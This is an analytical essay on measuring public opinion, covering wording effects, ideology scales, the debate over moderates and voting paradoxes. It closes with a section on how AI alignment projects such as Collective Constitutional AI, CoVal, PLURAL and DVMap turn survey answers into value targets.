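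A referendum shows what the majority of voters chose on one particular text. If respondents are then asked about the same text in a survey, researchers can mark the point on the scale where the vote was won or lost. But the wording of the text may have decided the result. *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?* (Bartels, 2003) describes a 1997 vote in Houston on ending the city's affirmative action programmes. Polls suggested that voters would agree to ban discrimination and "preferential treatment". The city council instead asked whether to ban affirmative action in city contracting and hiring, which would have had the same legal effect, and 55% voted no. In a 2014 study summarized in The Journalist's Resource's *State ballot questions and the power of wording*, the wording of ballot titles also influenced people's choices. Referendums also leave out everyone who doesn't vote, and most issues are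 never put to one.

Surveys can also describe a concrete choice and state its cost. "Should the government guarantee health insurance if your taxes rise by $500 a year?" is much clearer than asking whether the government should do more about health care. By varying the sum, a researcher can find the tax increase at which support drops below half. Priorities may also look quite different when people have to choose among them. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, Americans broadly agreed that AI's benefits should be shared, but statements about equal access and public investment came at the bottom of every ranking.

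It is difficult to decide which drawbacks to mention. Fathom also found that people preferred, by 66% to 23%, to ensure that work keeps its meaning and provides economic security, rather than let market forces decide. The question mentioned no drawbacks for either option. Quinnipiac's question about AI companies likewise mentioned safety but not the possible drawbacks of a delay. The best version of this method probably uses the terms of an actual bill and an official estimate of its cost, which leaves the pollster less to choose. Even then, respondents know that they will not have to pay.

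### Whether there is a majority preference to find

All these anchors depend on the assumption that the public has a preference and that a good enough question would reveal it. Bartels denies this in "Democracy with Attitudes". A citizen with definite policy preferences would give the same answer to any reasonable description of the same choice. People often don't, so he concludes that they have "attitudes but not preferences", and that on many issues there is no definite majority will for a government to follow.

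One of Bartels's examples comes from three experiments in the 1970s. Between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a communist to give a speech, but only about half as many would "forbid" it. He sees no sensible way to tell which figure is the public's true opinion. Reminding people of more considerations would not settle the matter, because nobody can raise every relevant one, and someone has to choose which to include.

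Bartels's 2003 essay calls people's attitudes real and says they are not irrational in the ordinary sense, although Druckman (2001) cites him in discussing the view that such effects show citizens to be incompetent. Latent-variable models measure these attitudes, so they do not refute him. His argument would lead one to expect a scale of attitudes with no natural zero.

Some of Bartels's evidence is weaker than the speech experiments. Of the Americans who chose the most permissive option on abortion in 1996, which always leaves the decision to the woman, 39% supported a ban on certain late-term abortions a year later. Bartels takes this as a sign that even opinions on abortion depend on the question. But the first answer came from the old four-option item, which doesn't mention the stage of pregnancy. Someone who would allow abortion for any reason until late in pregnancy could have a definite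 preference and give both answers.

Broockman's data also count against a sweeping version of the argument, because they show that people have lasting views on particular policies as well as a general leaning to the left or right. When he interviewed 515 people again about two months later, answers on the same issue correlated at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.13 for answers on different issues. But the wording was the same both times, so the result does not show that another wording would have produced the same majority.

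Stimson instead argues that the public as a whole can respond to what the government does in an orderly way, even though many people pay little attention to politics. Their random reactions cancel out when a survey adds them up, while reactions that many people share do not. If opinion moves left under every wording, politicians who also move left are following the public, even if no poll can show where the public wants them to stop. Stimson calls this movement orderly, not correct, because adding up answers also strengthens shared mistakes. The argument preserves a form of democratic influence, but it does not help a government decide whether to pass a particular law.

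A better reply is that wording often changes the size of a majority without changing which side has it. In all five polls that Hendrix compared, more than half of respondents were worried about the pace of AI or wanted to slow it down, although the share varied by 22 points. Bartels himself warns against generalizing too far from striking examples. If a majority holds under the least favourable fair wording, nobody needs to decide which wording is best. Someone still has to judge which wordings are fair, but that is easier than finding the single correct one.

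The argument remains strong where equivalent wordings produce opposite majorities, as they apparently would have in Houston. Some philosophers would have people deliberate before answering, and the political scientist James Fishkin has had random samples of citizens discuss an issue with experts first. Bartels doubts that a few days of discussion would reconcile "forbid" with "not allow", but he does not test this directly.

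He thinks democratic theorists need moral reasons for preferring one wording to another. They cannot pick the wording that best reflects the public's preferences, because it is disputed whether such preferences exist. In Houston, the city council chose the wording, and opponents of affirmative action challenged it in court.

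## What a few dimensions leave out

A scale that combines a person's answers keeps only what those answers have in common, so it would lose information even if pollsters agreed on a fair wording for every issue. Some of what it discards is random error, but some may be opinion. A person can want the government to pay for health insurance but not to guarantee jobs, and an average of the two answers shows neither view.

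### Lasting answers that the shared attitude does not explain

In the 1992 American National Election Studies, people's answers to two different economic items correlated at about 0.21 on average. Their answers to the same item in 1992 and 1996 correlated at about 0.42. Ansolabehere and colleagues used these items to show how stable a long scale can be, but the two correlations also show that the items had more in them than one attitude and noise. To see why, divide an answer into three parts:

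answer = shared attitude + item-specific part + random error

Two different items in the same survey correlate only through the general attitude they share, so if each item has a variance of 1, that attitude accounts for about 21% of it. Random error in 1992 does not predict random error in 1996. Without a lasting item-specific part, answers to the same item in those two years would therefore correlate at 0.21 at most, and at less if anyone's general attitude had changed. The other 0.21 of the observed correlation has to come from something specific to the item that lasts for years.

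The item-specific part is probably larger than that, because people change. If the lasting parts correlate at 0.84 between interviews, as in the earlier model of the 1990 and 1992 data, the item-specific part is 0.42 / 0.84 − 0.21 = 0.29, or 29% of the variance. That model gave the same share.

A typical item's reliability is at least as high as its correlation with itself over time, which is 0.42. Removing all the random error would therefore raise the correlation between two typical items from 0.21 to at most 0.21 / 0.42, or 0.5. Broockman points out that Achen, who blamed vague questions for unstable answers, also found mostly low correlations between separate policy areas after correcting for error.

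Small groups of items may share some of this item-specific variance. Answers to several questions about health care may correlate more strongly with each other than with answers to questions about jobs, and a model with more dimensions would capture that.

The part of an answer that a few dimensions don't explain could be opinion or a reaction to the wording. Someone who gives left-wing answers elsewhere but opposes guaranteed jobs in both 1992 and 1996 may have a settled view of job guarantees, or may dislike the word "guarantee" and react to it both times. Either would make the item correlate with itself across the two years but not with the other items.

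Researchers could separate a lasting view on an issue from a lasting reaction to a question's wording by asking about each issue in two wordings at both interviews. Suppose that, over four years, answers correlated at 0.42 for the same wording, 0.36 for different wordings of one issue, and 0.21 for items on different issues. The lasting view on the issue would then account for 0.15 of the 0.42 (0.36 − 0.21), and the lasting reaction to the wording for 0.06 (0.42 − 0.36). With only one wording per issue, researchers could not separate these two amounts.

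### Ideology, issue-specific views and instability

*Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) estimates how much of public opinion is specific to single issues. It analyses 13 prominent issues from Broockman's survey, which offered respondents seven concrete policies on each issue. In January 2014, 1,137 Americans took the survey, and 513 of them took it again in late February.

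Their model assumes that a continuous leaning lies behind each answer, with cut-off points that turn it into one of the seven options. The leaning is the sum of three independent parts:

leaning = loading × ideology + issue-specific view + instability

Ideology here means only a person's position on the one dimension that best accounts for answers across all the issues. An issue-specific view is a lasting opinion on one issue that the person's other opinions do not predict. Instability is all the change in a person's answers between the two interviews.

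Averaged over the issues, ideology accounted for 14% of the variance, issue-specific views for 42% and instability for 45% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). These shares nearly follow from the two correlations in Broockman's data. The correlation for the same issue, 0.56, is the sum of the first two shares, and the correlation for different issues, 0.13, is close to the share for ideology alone. About three quarters of the lasting variation in opinion therefore lay outside the main dimension.

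Ideology mattered most for opinions on Medicare, taxes, social security and health care. Opinions on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, yet a person's general ideology barely helped predict them. Answers about unions were unstable and only weakly related to ideology, as Converse would have expected on an issue where many people have no real opinion.

Adding a second dimension raised ideology's share of the variance from 14% to 24% and left instability's share unchanged, so the increase came from the issue-specific share. The amount of opinion that counts as issue-specific therefore depends partly on how many dimensions the researcher allows. But even with two dimensions, issue-specific views made up about 31% of the variance.

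The method can detect strong ideology where it exists. On the issues that the survey put to both groups, one dimension explained 55% of the variance among state legislators and 15% among the public, so a scale that describes politicians well may describe voters badly.

The half of the sample that knew more about politics had more ideological and more stable views. In that half, ideology explained 23% of the variance and instability 38%, compared with 12% and 51% in the other half. Issue-specific views accounted for the remaining 39% and 37%. They were about equally important in both halves, which suggests they aren't just a product of ignorance.

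The number of answer options also affected the result. When Lauderdale and colleagues merged the seven options into three (left of current policy, current policy and right of it), the share for ideology rose to 20% and the share for instability fell by the same amount. People were more consistent about which way they wanted policy to move than about how far.

Some of the 42% may not be opinion. Both interviews used the same wording, so a lasting reaction to the text of an option counts as an issue-specific view. The concrete descriptions should have reduced such reactions, but the data cannot show by how much. Two interviews also cannot separate error from real changes of mind, although few people probably changed their minds on many issues within two months. Lauderdale and colleagues expect more instability on less prominent issues.

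Suppose, though, that all the lasting variation is opinion, and a researcher wants to know someone's view on one typical issue. Lasting opinion makes up 56% of the variance in answers, and ideology makes up 14%, so a perfect measure of ideology would explain 14 / 56, or 25%, of the variation in lasting opinion on that issue. Perfect scores on two dimensions would explain about 43%. A single answer to a question about the issue itself would explain 56%, despite its random error. Averaging answers to several differently worded questions about that issue would explain even more, because it would reduce the error and keep the issue-specific view.

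### Consistency and moderation

Broockman argues that ideology scores measure how consistently a person takes one side, so a middling score need not mean moderate views, though people often read it that way. Suppose a legislator favours slightly lower taxes and slightly stricter immigration rules. On a yes-or-no question about each issue, the legislator gives the conservative answer and gets the most conservative score possible. A voter who wants the government to take over all health care and deport every undocumented immigrant might give one liberal and one conservative answer and score in the middle, so the scale would make the legislator look more extreme than the voter.

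To test this, he estimated people's ideology from 21 yes-or-no questions with an item response model. He then counted how often the same people, when given seven options on an issue, chose a policy further left or right than most politicians go. If middling scores indicated moderate views, people with those scores should have chosen such policies less often than people at either end of the scale. They chose them about as often, and perhaps slightly more.

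The same problem affects comparisons between voters and politicians. On the typical issue, 18% of the public chose the compromise policy, as did 18% of the state legislators in Broockman's sample, which was not representative. The legislators chose outer policies slightly less often than the public did, yet their ideology scores were near the ends of the scale, while the public's were in the middle. Politically knowledgeable people also had more extreme scores than others but supported fewer outer policies.

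Random answers could produce part of this pattern. Four of the seven options are outer ones, so someone who answers at random will pick an outer policy 57% of the time, compared with about 45% for the public. The same person will usually get a middling score on the yes-or-no questions. Careless respondents would therefore make people in the middle of the scale look more extreme than they are. Broockman accepts that measurement error might change his results slightly, and the correlation of 0.56 between interviews is low enough that there could be a good deal of it.

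### The delegate paradox

Some real districts resemble Broockman's imaginary one, where a representative who followed every majority looked like an extremist. *The Delegate Paradox* (Ahler and Broockman, 2018) gives the example of Adam Schiff, a Democrat who represented a California district in the House of Representatives. It compares his votes on five bills from 2009 with the views of the five survey respondents in the middle of the district's ideological ranking.

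| Bill | Constituents on the liberal side | Schiff's vote | A hypothetical moderate's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | 4 of 5 | Liberal | Liberal |
| Children's health insurance | 4 of 5 | Liberal | Liberal |
| Economic stimulus | 3 of 5 | Liberal | Conservative |
| Clean energy | 3 of 5 | Liberal | Liberal |
| Affordable Care Act | 4 of 5 | Liberal | Liberal |

On average, the five constituents took the liberal side 72% of the time, and none of them did so on all five bills. Schiff's score of 100% is 28 points from their average, while the moderate's score of 80% is only 8 points away. But Schiff agreed with the constituents 72% of the time, and the moderate would have agreed with them 68% of the time. (The paper prints 64%, but the answers it lists give 68%.) The moderate scores closer to the constituents only because of a vote on the stimulus that most of them would have opposed.

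Ahler and Broockman then studied the whole House, using six years of a large survey that asked people how they would have voted on bills before Congress. For each district, they estimated the majority position on each bill and calculated the ideology score of an imaginary representative who always voted that way. The typical voter in most districts was near the middle of the scale, but the imaginary representatives split into a liberal group and a conservative group, much as real members do. Real members were even further apart, especially the Republicans, so following local majorities could explain only part of the divide.

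Most imaginary representatives who were closer to their district on the scale would have agreed with its voters on fewer issues than the real member did. Still, the real members often voted against the majority of their constituents. On average, Democrats voted with that majority 69% of the time and Republicans only 52%, barely above chance.

Ahler and Broockman tested whether voters care how close a politician is to them on an ideology scale. In early 2014, 1,240 people answered 27 yes-or-no policy questions. Two months later, 513 of them chose between pairs of imaginary politicians, each with stated positions on four of the issues. People tended to prefer the politician with the closer ideology score, but apparently only because that politician usually agreed with them on more issues. Among pairs with the same difference in agreement, closeness on the scale did not predict the choice.

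The paradox depends on accepting the measured majority on each bill as the real one. Ahler and Broockman note that random error in individual answers would not bias their estimates of which side had the majority. However, a loaded description of a bill could bias those estimates. Three of Schiff's five constituents supported the stimulus, and if harsher wording had changed one supporter's answer, a representative who followed the majority would have voted the other way.

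### The dispute over "Moderates"

Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, object that people can get middling scores because they hold moderate views, mix liberal views with conservative ones, or are not paying attention. Fowler and colleagues try to separate these three groups by looking at which questions each person answers liberally.

Suppose a survey has three questions, and the conservative answer is least popular on the first and most popular on the third. A person whose views follow a single dimension should be liberal on all three, on the first two, on the first only, or on none. Someone who is conservative on the first question and liberal on the other two doesn't fit any of these patterns. With many questions, such exceptions help distinguish a moderate from someone with a mixture of views.

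Real answers also contain errors, so Fowler and colleagues use a mixture model, which estimates the probability that each person belongs to each of three types:

- An ideologue's answers follow an item response model with one dimension. Liberals, moderates and conservatives can all be ideologues in this sense.
- A "Conversian", named after Philip Converse, has real views that do not fit the dimension. The model gives each question its own probability of a conservative answer, which is the same for all Conversians.
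- An inattentive person has a 50% chance of giving either answer to any question.

In an analysis of 285,485 survey responses from 2010 to 2018, an estimated 72.8% of respondents were ideologues, 20.7% were Conversians and 6.5% were inattentive. Near the middle of the scale, ideologues usually made up a little more than half of respondents, and almost all the rest were Conversians.

Two questions provided a check, one on whether to abolish the minimum wage and one on whether to raise it to $15 an hour. People who reject both changes have a moderate view on this issue, and the ideologues with middling scores were much more likely than the other groups to reject both. On other questions, which Fowler and colleagues had not used to classify people, these moderates took fewer extreme positions than liberals or conservatives. Inattentive people took the most, which might explain why Broockman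 found so much extremism in the middle. This second check is weaker because it counted any position chosen by fewer than 35% of respondents as extreme, and an unpopular position need not be extreme.

Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique also titled *Moderates*, argue that the model greatly overcounts ideologues. Ideologues can be anywhere along a line from left to right, but Conversians must all share one profile of views. Suppose this profile fits libertarians, who are conservative on economic questions and liberal on social ones, and gives each of their usual answers a probability of 90%. People with exactly the opposite views fit the left-right line just as badly, but the profile gives each of their usual answers a probability of only 10%. A position in the middle of the line may give those answers a probability of about 50%, so the model will tend to classify these people as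 moderate ideologues, even if none of their views is moderate.

They tested the model on simulated answers to 75 questions about 15 issues from three groups of 5,000 people. In the first group, people's views on different issues were unrelated. In the second, ideology determined half of the variation in views on each issue, and in the third it determined all of the variation. A third of the views in every group were moderate.

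| How far ideology determined people's views | Classified as ideologues | Classified as Conversians | Classified as moderate ideologues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 75% | 25% | 44% |
| Half | 88% | 12% | 24% |
| Completely | 94% | 6% | 18% |

The last column is a subset of the first. The model classified three quarters of the people with no ideology as ideologues. It also classified people with no ideology as moderates more than twice as often as it did real ideologues, although their views on the issues were no more moderate.

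Few real people have unrelated views on 15 issues, so this simulation shows that the model can fail, but not how badly it failed on real surveys. In a more damaging test, Broockman and Lauderdale created artificial answers with the same correlations between questions as the real surveys, but generated everyone's answers by a single process, with no separate types of people. The model still classified about the same proportion of people as ideologues. An estimate of 73% is therefore poor evidence that 73% of Americans belong to a distinct ideological type.

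Fowler and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their minimum wage result still shows that some people with middling scores hold a moderate view on at least one issue. They found that one dimension describes 73% of people better than two particular alternatives do, which is compatible with the finding that one dimension of ideology explains only 14% of the variance in answers. One dimension could be the best of the three descriptions for most people and still be a poor guide to their views on any particular issue. Fowler and colleagues accept that a person's past answer to a question predicts their next answer to it better than their general ideology does.

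Newer surveys mostly suggest that self-described moderates have mixed views. In *A Political Spectrograph*, Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg (2026) asked 508 Americans to place themselves between liberal and conservative, both overall and on each of 13 issues. People near the middle overall varied more from issue to issue than people near the ends, and the limits of the scale could not fully explain the difference. Their average placement across the issues was still close to their overall one. The newsletter Strength In Numbers (2026) describes a study in which Blue Rose Research asked thousands of Americans about their ideal party and used a language model to group the answers. Most self-described moderates fell into left-wing, right-wing, anti-system or affordability-focused groups rather than centrist ones. This is only indirect evidence about moderation on issues, because an ideal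 party is a looser idea than a set of policy positions.

A single yes-or-no question cannot identify a moderate, because moderates and extremists on the same side give the same answer. Broockman and Lauderdale recommend asking about a range of policies on each issue and interviewing the same people more than once. With enough issues, researchers could then distinguish people who repeatedly choose moderate policies from those who repeatedly choose a mixture of extreme ones.

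### Ostrogorski's paradox

Scales and single-issue majorities can conflict even if every answer is free of error and every question is fairly worded. *The Ostrogorski Paradox* (Kelly, 1989) gives an example with five voters and three issues. In the version below, parties X and Y take opposite sides on every issue, and each voter supports the party they agree with more often.

| Voter | Taxes | Housing | Transport | Party the voter supports |
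|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Result | Y wins 3–2 | Y wins 3–2 | Y wins 3–2 | X wins 3–2 |

Most voters side with X on most issues, yet Y has the majority on every issue. Each of X's three supporters disagrees with X on a different issue and joins Y's two supporters to give Y a majority on it.

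The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described this paradox in 1976 and named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, who had warned of the harm of mixing issues in one contest. The same year, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe published a related version, which the table also illustrates. If the voters decide each issue separately, Y's side wins all three votes, and three of the five voters lose on most issues.

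A scale that measures how often people side with X would give these voters scores of 67%, 67%, 67%, 0% and 0%. Three of the five scores are above 50%, but the average is 40%, the same as X's support on each issue. The voters therefore appear to favour X if a researcher counts the people above the scale's midpoint, but Y if the researcher averages their scores.

A compromise party would still leave no overall winner. Suppose party Z agrees with X on taxes and housing and with Y on transport. Z beats X by three votes to two, because they differ only on transport, where most voters prefer Y's position. Y beats Z by two votes to one, since voters 2 and 3 agree equally with both. But X beats Y. Kelly proves that, with three issues, whenever the paradox occurs, every combination of positions loses to at least one other.

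The paradox seems to be rare. Kelly simulated 100,000 electorates of each size, with every voter equally likely to take either side on each issue. With three issues, the paradox occurred in about 1.5% of electorates with five voters and 3.6% of those with 21. With seven issues and 21 voters, it occurred in only 0.7%. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* reports that the probability of a strict form stays below 2% in large electorates with three issues, however closely voters' opinions follow party lines. Neither calculation allows for politicians who choose which issues to combine. In the example, X's supporters would want one vote on all three issues, and Y's would want three separate votes.

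## How AI projects turn public answers into value targets

Developers who want an AI system to reflect public values need a value target. This is the statement or data that defines the values they train the system to follow or judge it by. It may be a list of principles, a set of answers ranked from best to worst, or a country's average survey scores. All of these are built from people's answers to questions, so random errors and wording effects in those answers can carry over into the target.

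Many targets are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method. People compare or rate a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the model on the comparisons without a reward model.

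### Principles chosen by vote

An early project, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. The AI company Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, so most people saw only a small part of the list.

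Polis finds groups of like-minded people from the votes alone. It scores agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. Principal component analysis, a close relative of the factor model, then finds the two dimensions along which people's votes differ most. A clustering method groups people whose positions on those dimensions are close. Polis tries several numbers of groups and keeps the one that separates people most cleanly, which was two in this case.

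The platform then scores each statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agree with it. Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and the other 20%. If 95% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agree with a statement, 84% of all participants agree with it, but it scores only 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.38. A statement that 75% of each group agrees with scores 0.56 and ranks higher, even though fewer participants agree with it overall.

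Anthropic kept the statements with high scores, removed duplicates and rewrote those that remained as instructions for choosing between two answers. It left out statements about whether to put the common good or individual liberty first because they divided the groups. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on a standard test than the one trained on Anthropic's own principles. The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics.

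The latent dimensions served only to find the groups. Each statement then passed or failed on the votes for its own wording, and the scoring rule favours mild wording. Suppose the two groups sit at −1 and 1 on a dimension, and a statement has a discrimination of 1.5. If its difficulty is 0, 18% of one group and 82% of the other agree with it, and it scores 0.15. If softer wording lowers the difficulty to −2.5, 90% and 99% agree, and it scores 0.90. The softer version would enter the constitution even though nobody's views had changed. Participants who tended to agree with everything would also have raised every score.

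### Ranked answers and rated criteria

People can judge examples of a chatbot's behaviour instead of voting on principles. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts where the best behaviour was debatable, and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI wrote the prompts with a language model and generated three of the four answers to represent different opinions about how to respond.

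OpenAI compared these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

On any pair of answers, a single ranking can agree with at most the majority of participants. So if the 80% refers to pairs, participants must have split by at least 80 to 20 on average. That is a lot of agreement on prompts chosen for being debatable, and it may partly reflect differences in quality between the four answers. The figure also depends on the model that interpreted the Spec, as OpenAI acknowledges.

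Wording could affect the rankings through both the prompt and the answers, since a person may prefer an answer for its tone or length instead of its position. Wording had a further effect when a researcher or a reasoning model tried to infer a general rule from the rankings. Participants did not check the proposed rules. OpenAI's staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected others as impractical or contrary to the company's principles.

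In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recorded reasons as well as rankings in the same study. After ranking the answers to a prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (the answer should avoid this) to 10 (it should do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which other participants did not see. After removing unclear and irrelevant entries, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

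One version of the dataset, CoVal-full, keeps them all, including those that conflict. An answer earns credit for every criterion that it meets:

credit = average rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The researchers add up the credits and divide by the highest total possible. Because the fourth root grows slowly, a criterion rated 10 by its author alone earns as much credit as one rated 5 on average by 16 people. The single rating contains all of one person's random error, which averaging over 16 people would reduce.

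Several items on one attitude make an attitude scale more reliable, but in CoVal-full, several criteria on one quality also give that quality more weight, because the criteria define a good answer. For a prompt about universal basic income, at least four criteria are differently worded requests for real-world data or examples, so evidence counts several times. The smaller version, CoVal-core, avoids this because language models and human reviewers merged repetitive criteria and kept up to four compatible ones with high ratings. The resulting target is more coherent, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants.

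The phrasing of the criteria can also affect the ratings. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, participants gave positive average ratings both to leaving out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and to including relevant Islamic context. Different people may have wanted different things, but a habit of rating every criterion positively would produce the same result. Some criteria are phrased negatively, so a participant who wanted the answer to mention Senegal had to give a negative score to an instruction not to mention it.

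To test the scores, the researchers had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time. The scores ordered about 75% of pairs the same way as the average ranking of everyone who saw the prompt. Averaging over people probably explains much of the difference. CoVal-core, which has far fewer criteria than CoVal-full, predicted rankings equally well, so most of the extra detail added little to the predictions.

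### Survey answers rewritten as training examples

Both OpenAI projects had to recruit their own participants. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used an existing survey, the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the World Values Survey with its European counterpart and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The researchers sorted the questions back into the 59 groups in which interviewers had asked them, such as a list of qualities children might learn at home. They kept the 41 groups about how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, and dropped those about facts, habits and religious belief. Two coders separately judged which groups concerned values, and agreed on about 80% of the groups.

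The researchers then sampled 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education. For each person and group of questions, a language model received the person's background and answers and wrote five short comparisons. Each comparison has a dilemma someone might bring to a chatbot, a reply that fits the person's views and a reply that opposes them. A second step expanded the replies into full-length advice. The researchers report about 500,000 comparisons, although five for each combination of 2,000 people and 41 question groups would make 410,000.

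Grouping the questions gives the language model some of the benefit of a multi-item scale. It can infer someone's priorities better from how important they find family, work and leisure than from one answer. But if someone misread a question, the mistake carries into all five comparisons, so they are not five separate measurements of the person, and having more of them does not make the data more reliable. Pooling answers from 100 people in a country reduces the effect of their independent mistakes, but a translation that misleads most of them still affects the whole country's data.

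The language model also adds wording. One comparison, based on the answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties, concerns a factory worker considering an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month. The preferred reply advises against joining. A person who disapproves of unofficial strikes in general might well support one over dangerous machinery, and the survey answer cannot show whether this woman would. Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 comparisons by hand and judged that 98% were faithful to the survey answers, but this check cannot show whether respondents would give the same answers about the scenarios.

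The researchers trained separate versions of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested them on 900 dilemmas based on GLOBE, a study of middle managers that scored countries on nine cultural dimensions. Another language model rated each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared each version's average ratings with its country's scores. The average error fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). The models were trained on individuals' answers but tested against country averages on a few broad dimensions.

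People also judged which of two replies was more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's reply over the original model's 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan, and 58% in Brazil, though the result in Brazil was not significantly better than chance. These tests used the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most, so the preference for the trained model would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

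The GLOBE profiles of two of the five countries differ by 0.49 points on average, but the models trained for them differ by only 0.09, about 18% as much. Training reduced the India model's error from 1.30 to 0.94, so its scores must have moved by at least 0.36 points on average. Since the five models ended up so close together, most of that movement was probably common to all of them. The remaining error for India is also nearly twice the average difference between two countries. PLURAL therefore seems to have made the models less like their Western-leaning starting point, but only slightly more Indian or more Japanese.

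Agarwal and colleagues attribute much of this loss to the training method. When they trained the models to imitate the preferred replies rather than learn from comparisons, the models kept up to 30% of the variation. A simple classifier could identify a person's country from the comparisons 78% of the time, against 20% by chance, so the survey data are not the main obstacle.

### One question for each value

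In *DVMap*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) chose 16 World Values Survey questions that overlapped as little as possible, whereas PLURAL keeps related questions together. Each question covers a different subject, such as family, religion, happiness or confidence in the police. The researchers then trained language models to predict a person's answer from an 11-part profile that includes country, age, income, education and religion.

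Avoiding overlap lets 16 questions cover many values, but it leaves only one answer per value, so there is nothing to average. If each question has a reliability of 0.49, so does the measure of each value. Asking about four values in four ways each would have raised the reliability to 0.79, by the Spearman–Brown formula. With one question per value, the researchers also cannot separate an attitude to the subject from a reaction to the wording.

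After DVMap training, the small open model Qwen3-8B predicted 48.6% of answers exactly. The much larger GPT-4o reached 48.5% without the training, and DeepSeek-v3.2 reached 45.1%. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because each "correct" answer is what one person said on one occasion.

To reduce this noise, Zhu and colleagues checked whether people with the same profile agreed. When they gave different answers to a question, all of those answers were discarded, which removed about 9% of the data. But only about a third of the people shared a profile with anyone else. For the other two thirds, a profile's "consensus" is one person's answer, which passes the check however careless it was. Where people do share a profile, the check cannot distinguish careless answers from real disagreement between people of the same age, income and religion.

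With a smaller model, dropping the disputed answers gave an accuracy of 47.9%, compared with 46.5% when the researchers kept them and used the majority answer. The test examples also came from the filtered dataset, so this result shows that the rule helps on profiles without recorded disagreement, but not whether it helps on contested ones.

A further test shows that similar wording is a poor guide to whether two questions measure the same attitude. The training question was about how much people trusted those they knew personally, and the test question was about trust in people they were meeting for the first time. A language model's numerical representations of the two questions were almost identical, yet DVMap training made predictions for the second question 6% worse. Training on confidence in the police improved predictions about the courts by 13%, although that pair was no closer in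 wording. Trusting people one knows is evidently a different attitude from trusting strangers. Comparing the text of the questions missed this difference, but correlating people's answers to them would have revealed it.

### Systems built on latent dimensions

None of these projects fits a latent-variable model and uses people's positions as the target. Low-rank reward models come closer. They learn a few scoring rules that all users share, and give each person their own set of weights:

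score of an answer for one person = weight 1 × rule 1 + weight 2 × rule 2 + …

This is a factor model of preferences, and a handful of answers can be enough to estimate a new person's weights. *Aplaud* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a related design to predict a person's survey answers, typically from 20 to 40 earlier ones. It adjusts a language model along directions learned from everyone, then adds a small personal correction that can capture issue-specific views the shared directions miss.

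Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, is the best-known latent-factor system in public use. It decides which notes to display, not how an AI model should behave, but researchers have proposed the same method for other ranking and governance problems. Users write notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, give the equation that predicts each rating:

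predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is a constant for the whole system. The rater's intercept, i(rater), measures how generously that person rates notes in general, so including it corrects for a habit much like acquiescence. The two factors, f, place raters and notes on a single dimension of viewpoint, which mostly runs from left to right. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's intercept, i(note), is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for viewpoint and generosity.

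The system publishes a note when this intercept is high enough. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the method under the system's original name, set the threshold at 0.40. Suppose that μ is 0.30, every rater is equally generous, and 80% of raters are at 1 on the viewpoint dimension while the rest are at −1. Ignoring the software's penalties on large values, the results for two notes might be as follows.

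| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from people at 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from people at −1 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from everyone | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Note's factor | 0.40 | 0 |
| Note's intercept | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Note A is more popular, but its popularity comes from one side, so the model attributes much of it to viewpoint. Only note B passes the threshold. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that a divisive note gets a large factor and a small intercept, while a note that both sides like gets the reverse.

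A political scientist who fitted the same equation to a survey would usually keep f(rater), each person's position on the dimension, and treat the intercepts as features of the questions. Community Notes estimates the dimension to remove it, then acts on what remains. Two systems could therefore fit nearly the same latent-variable model to the same answers and use it for opposite purposes.

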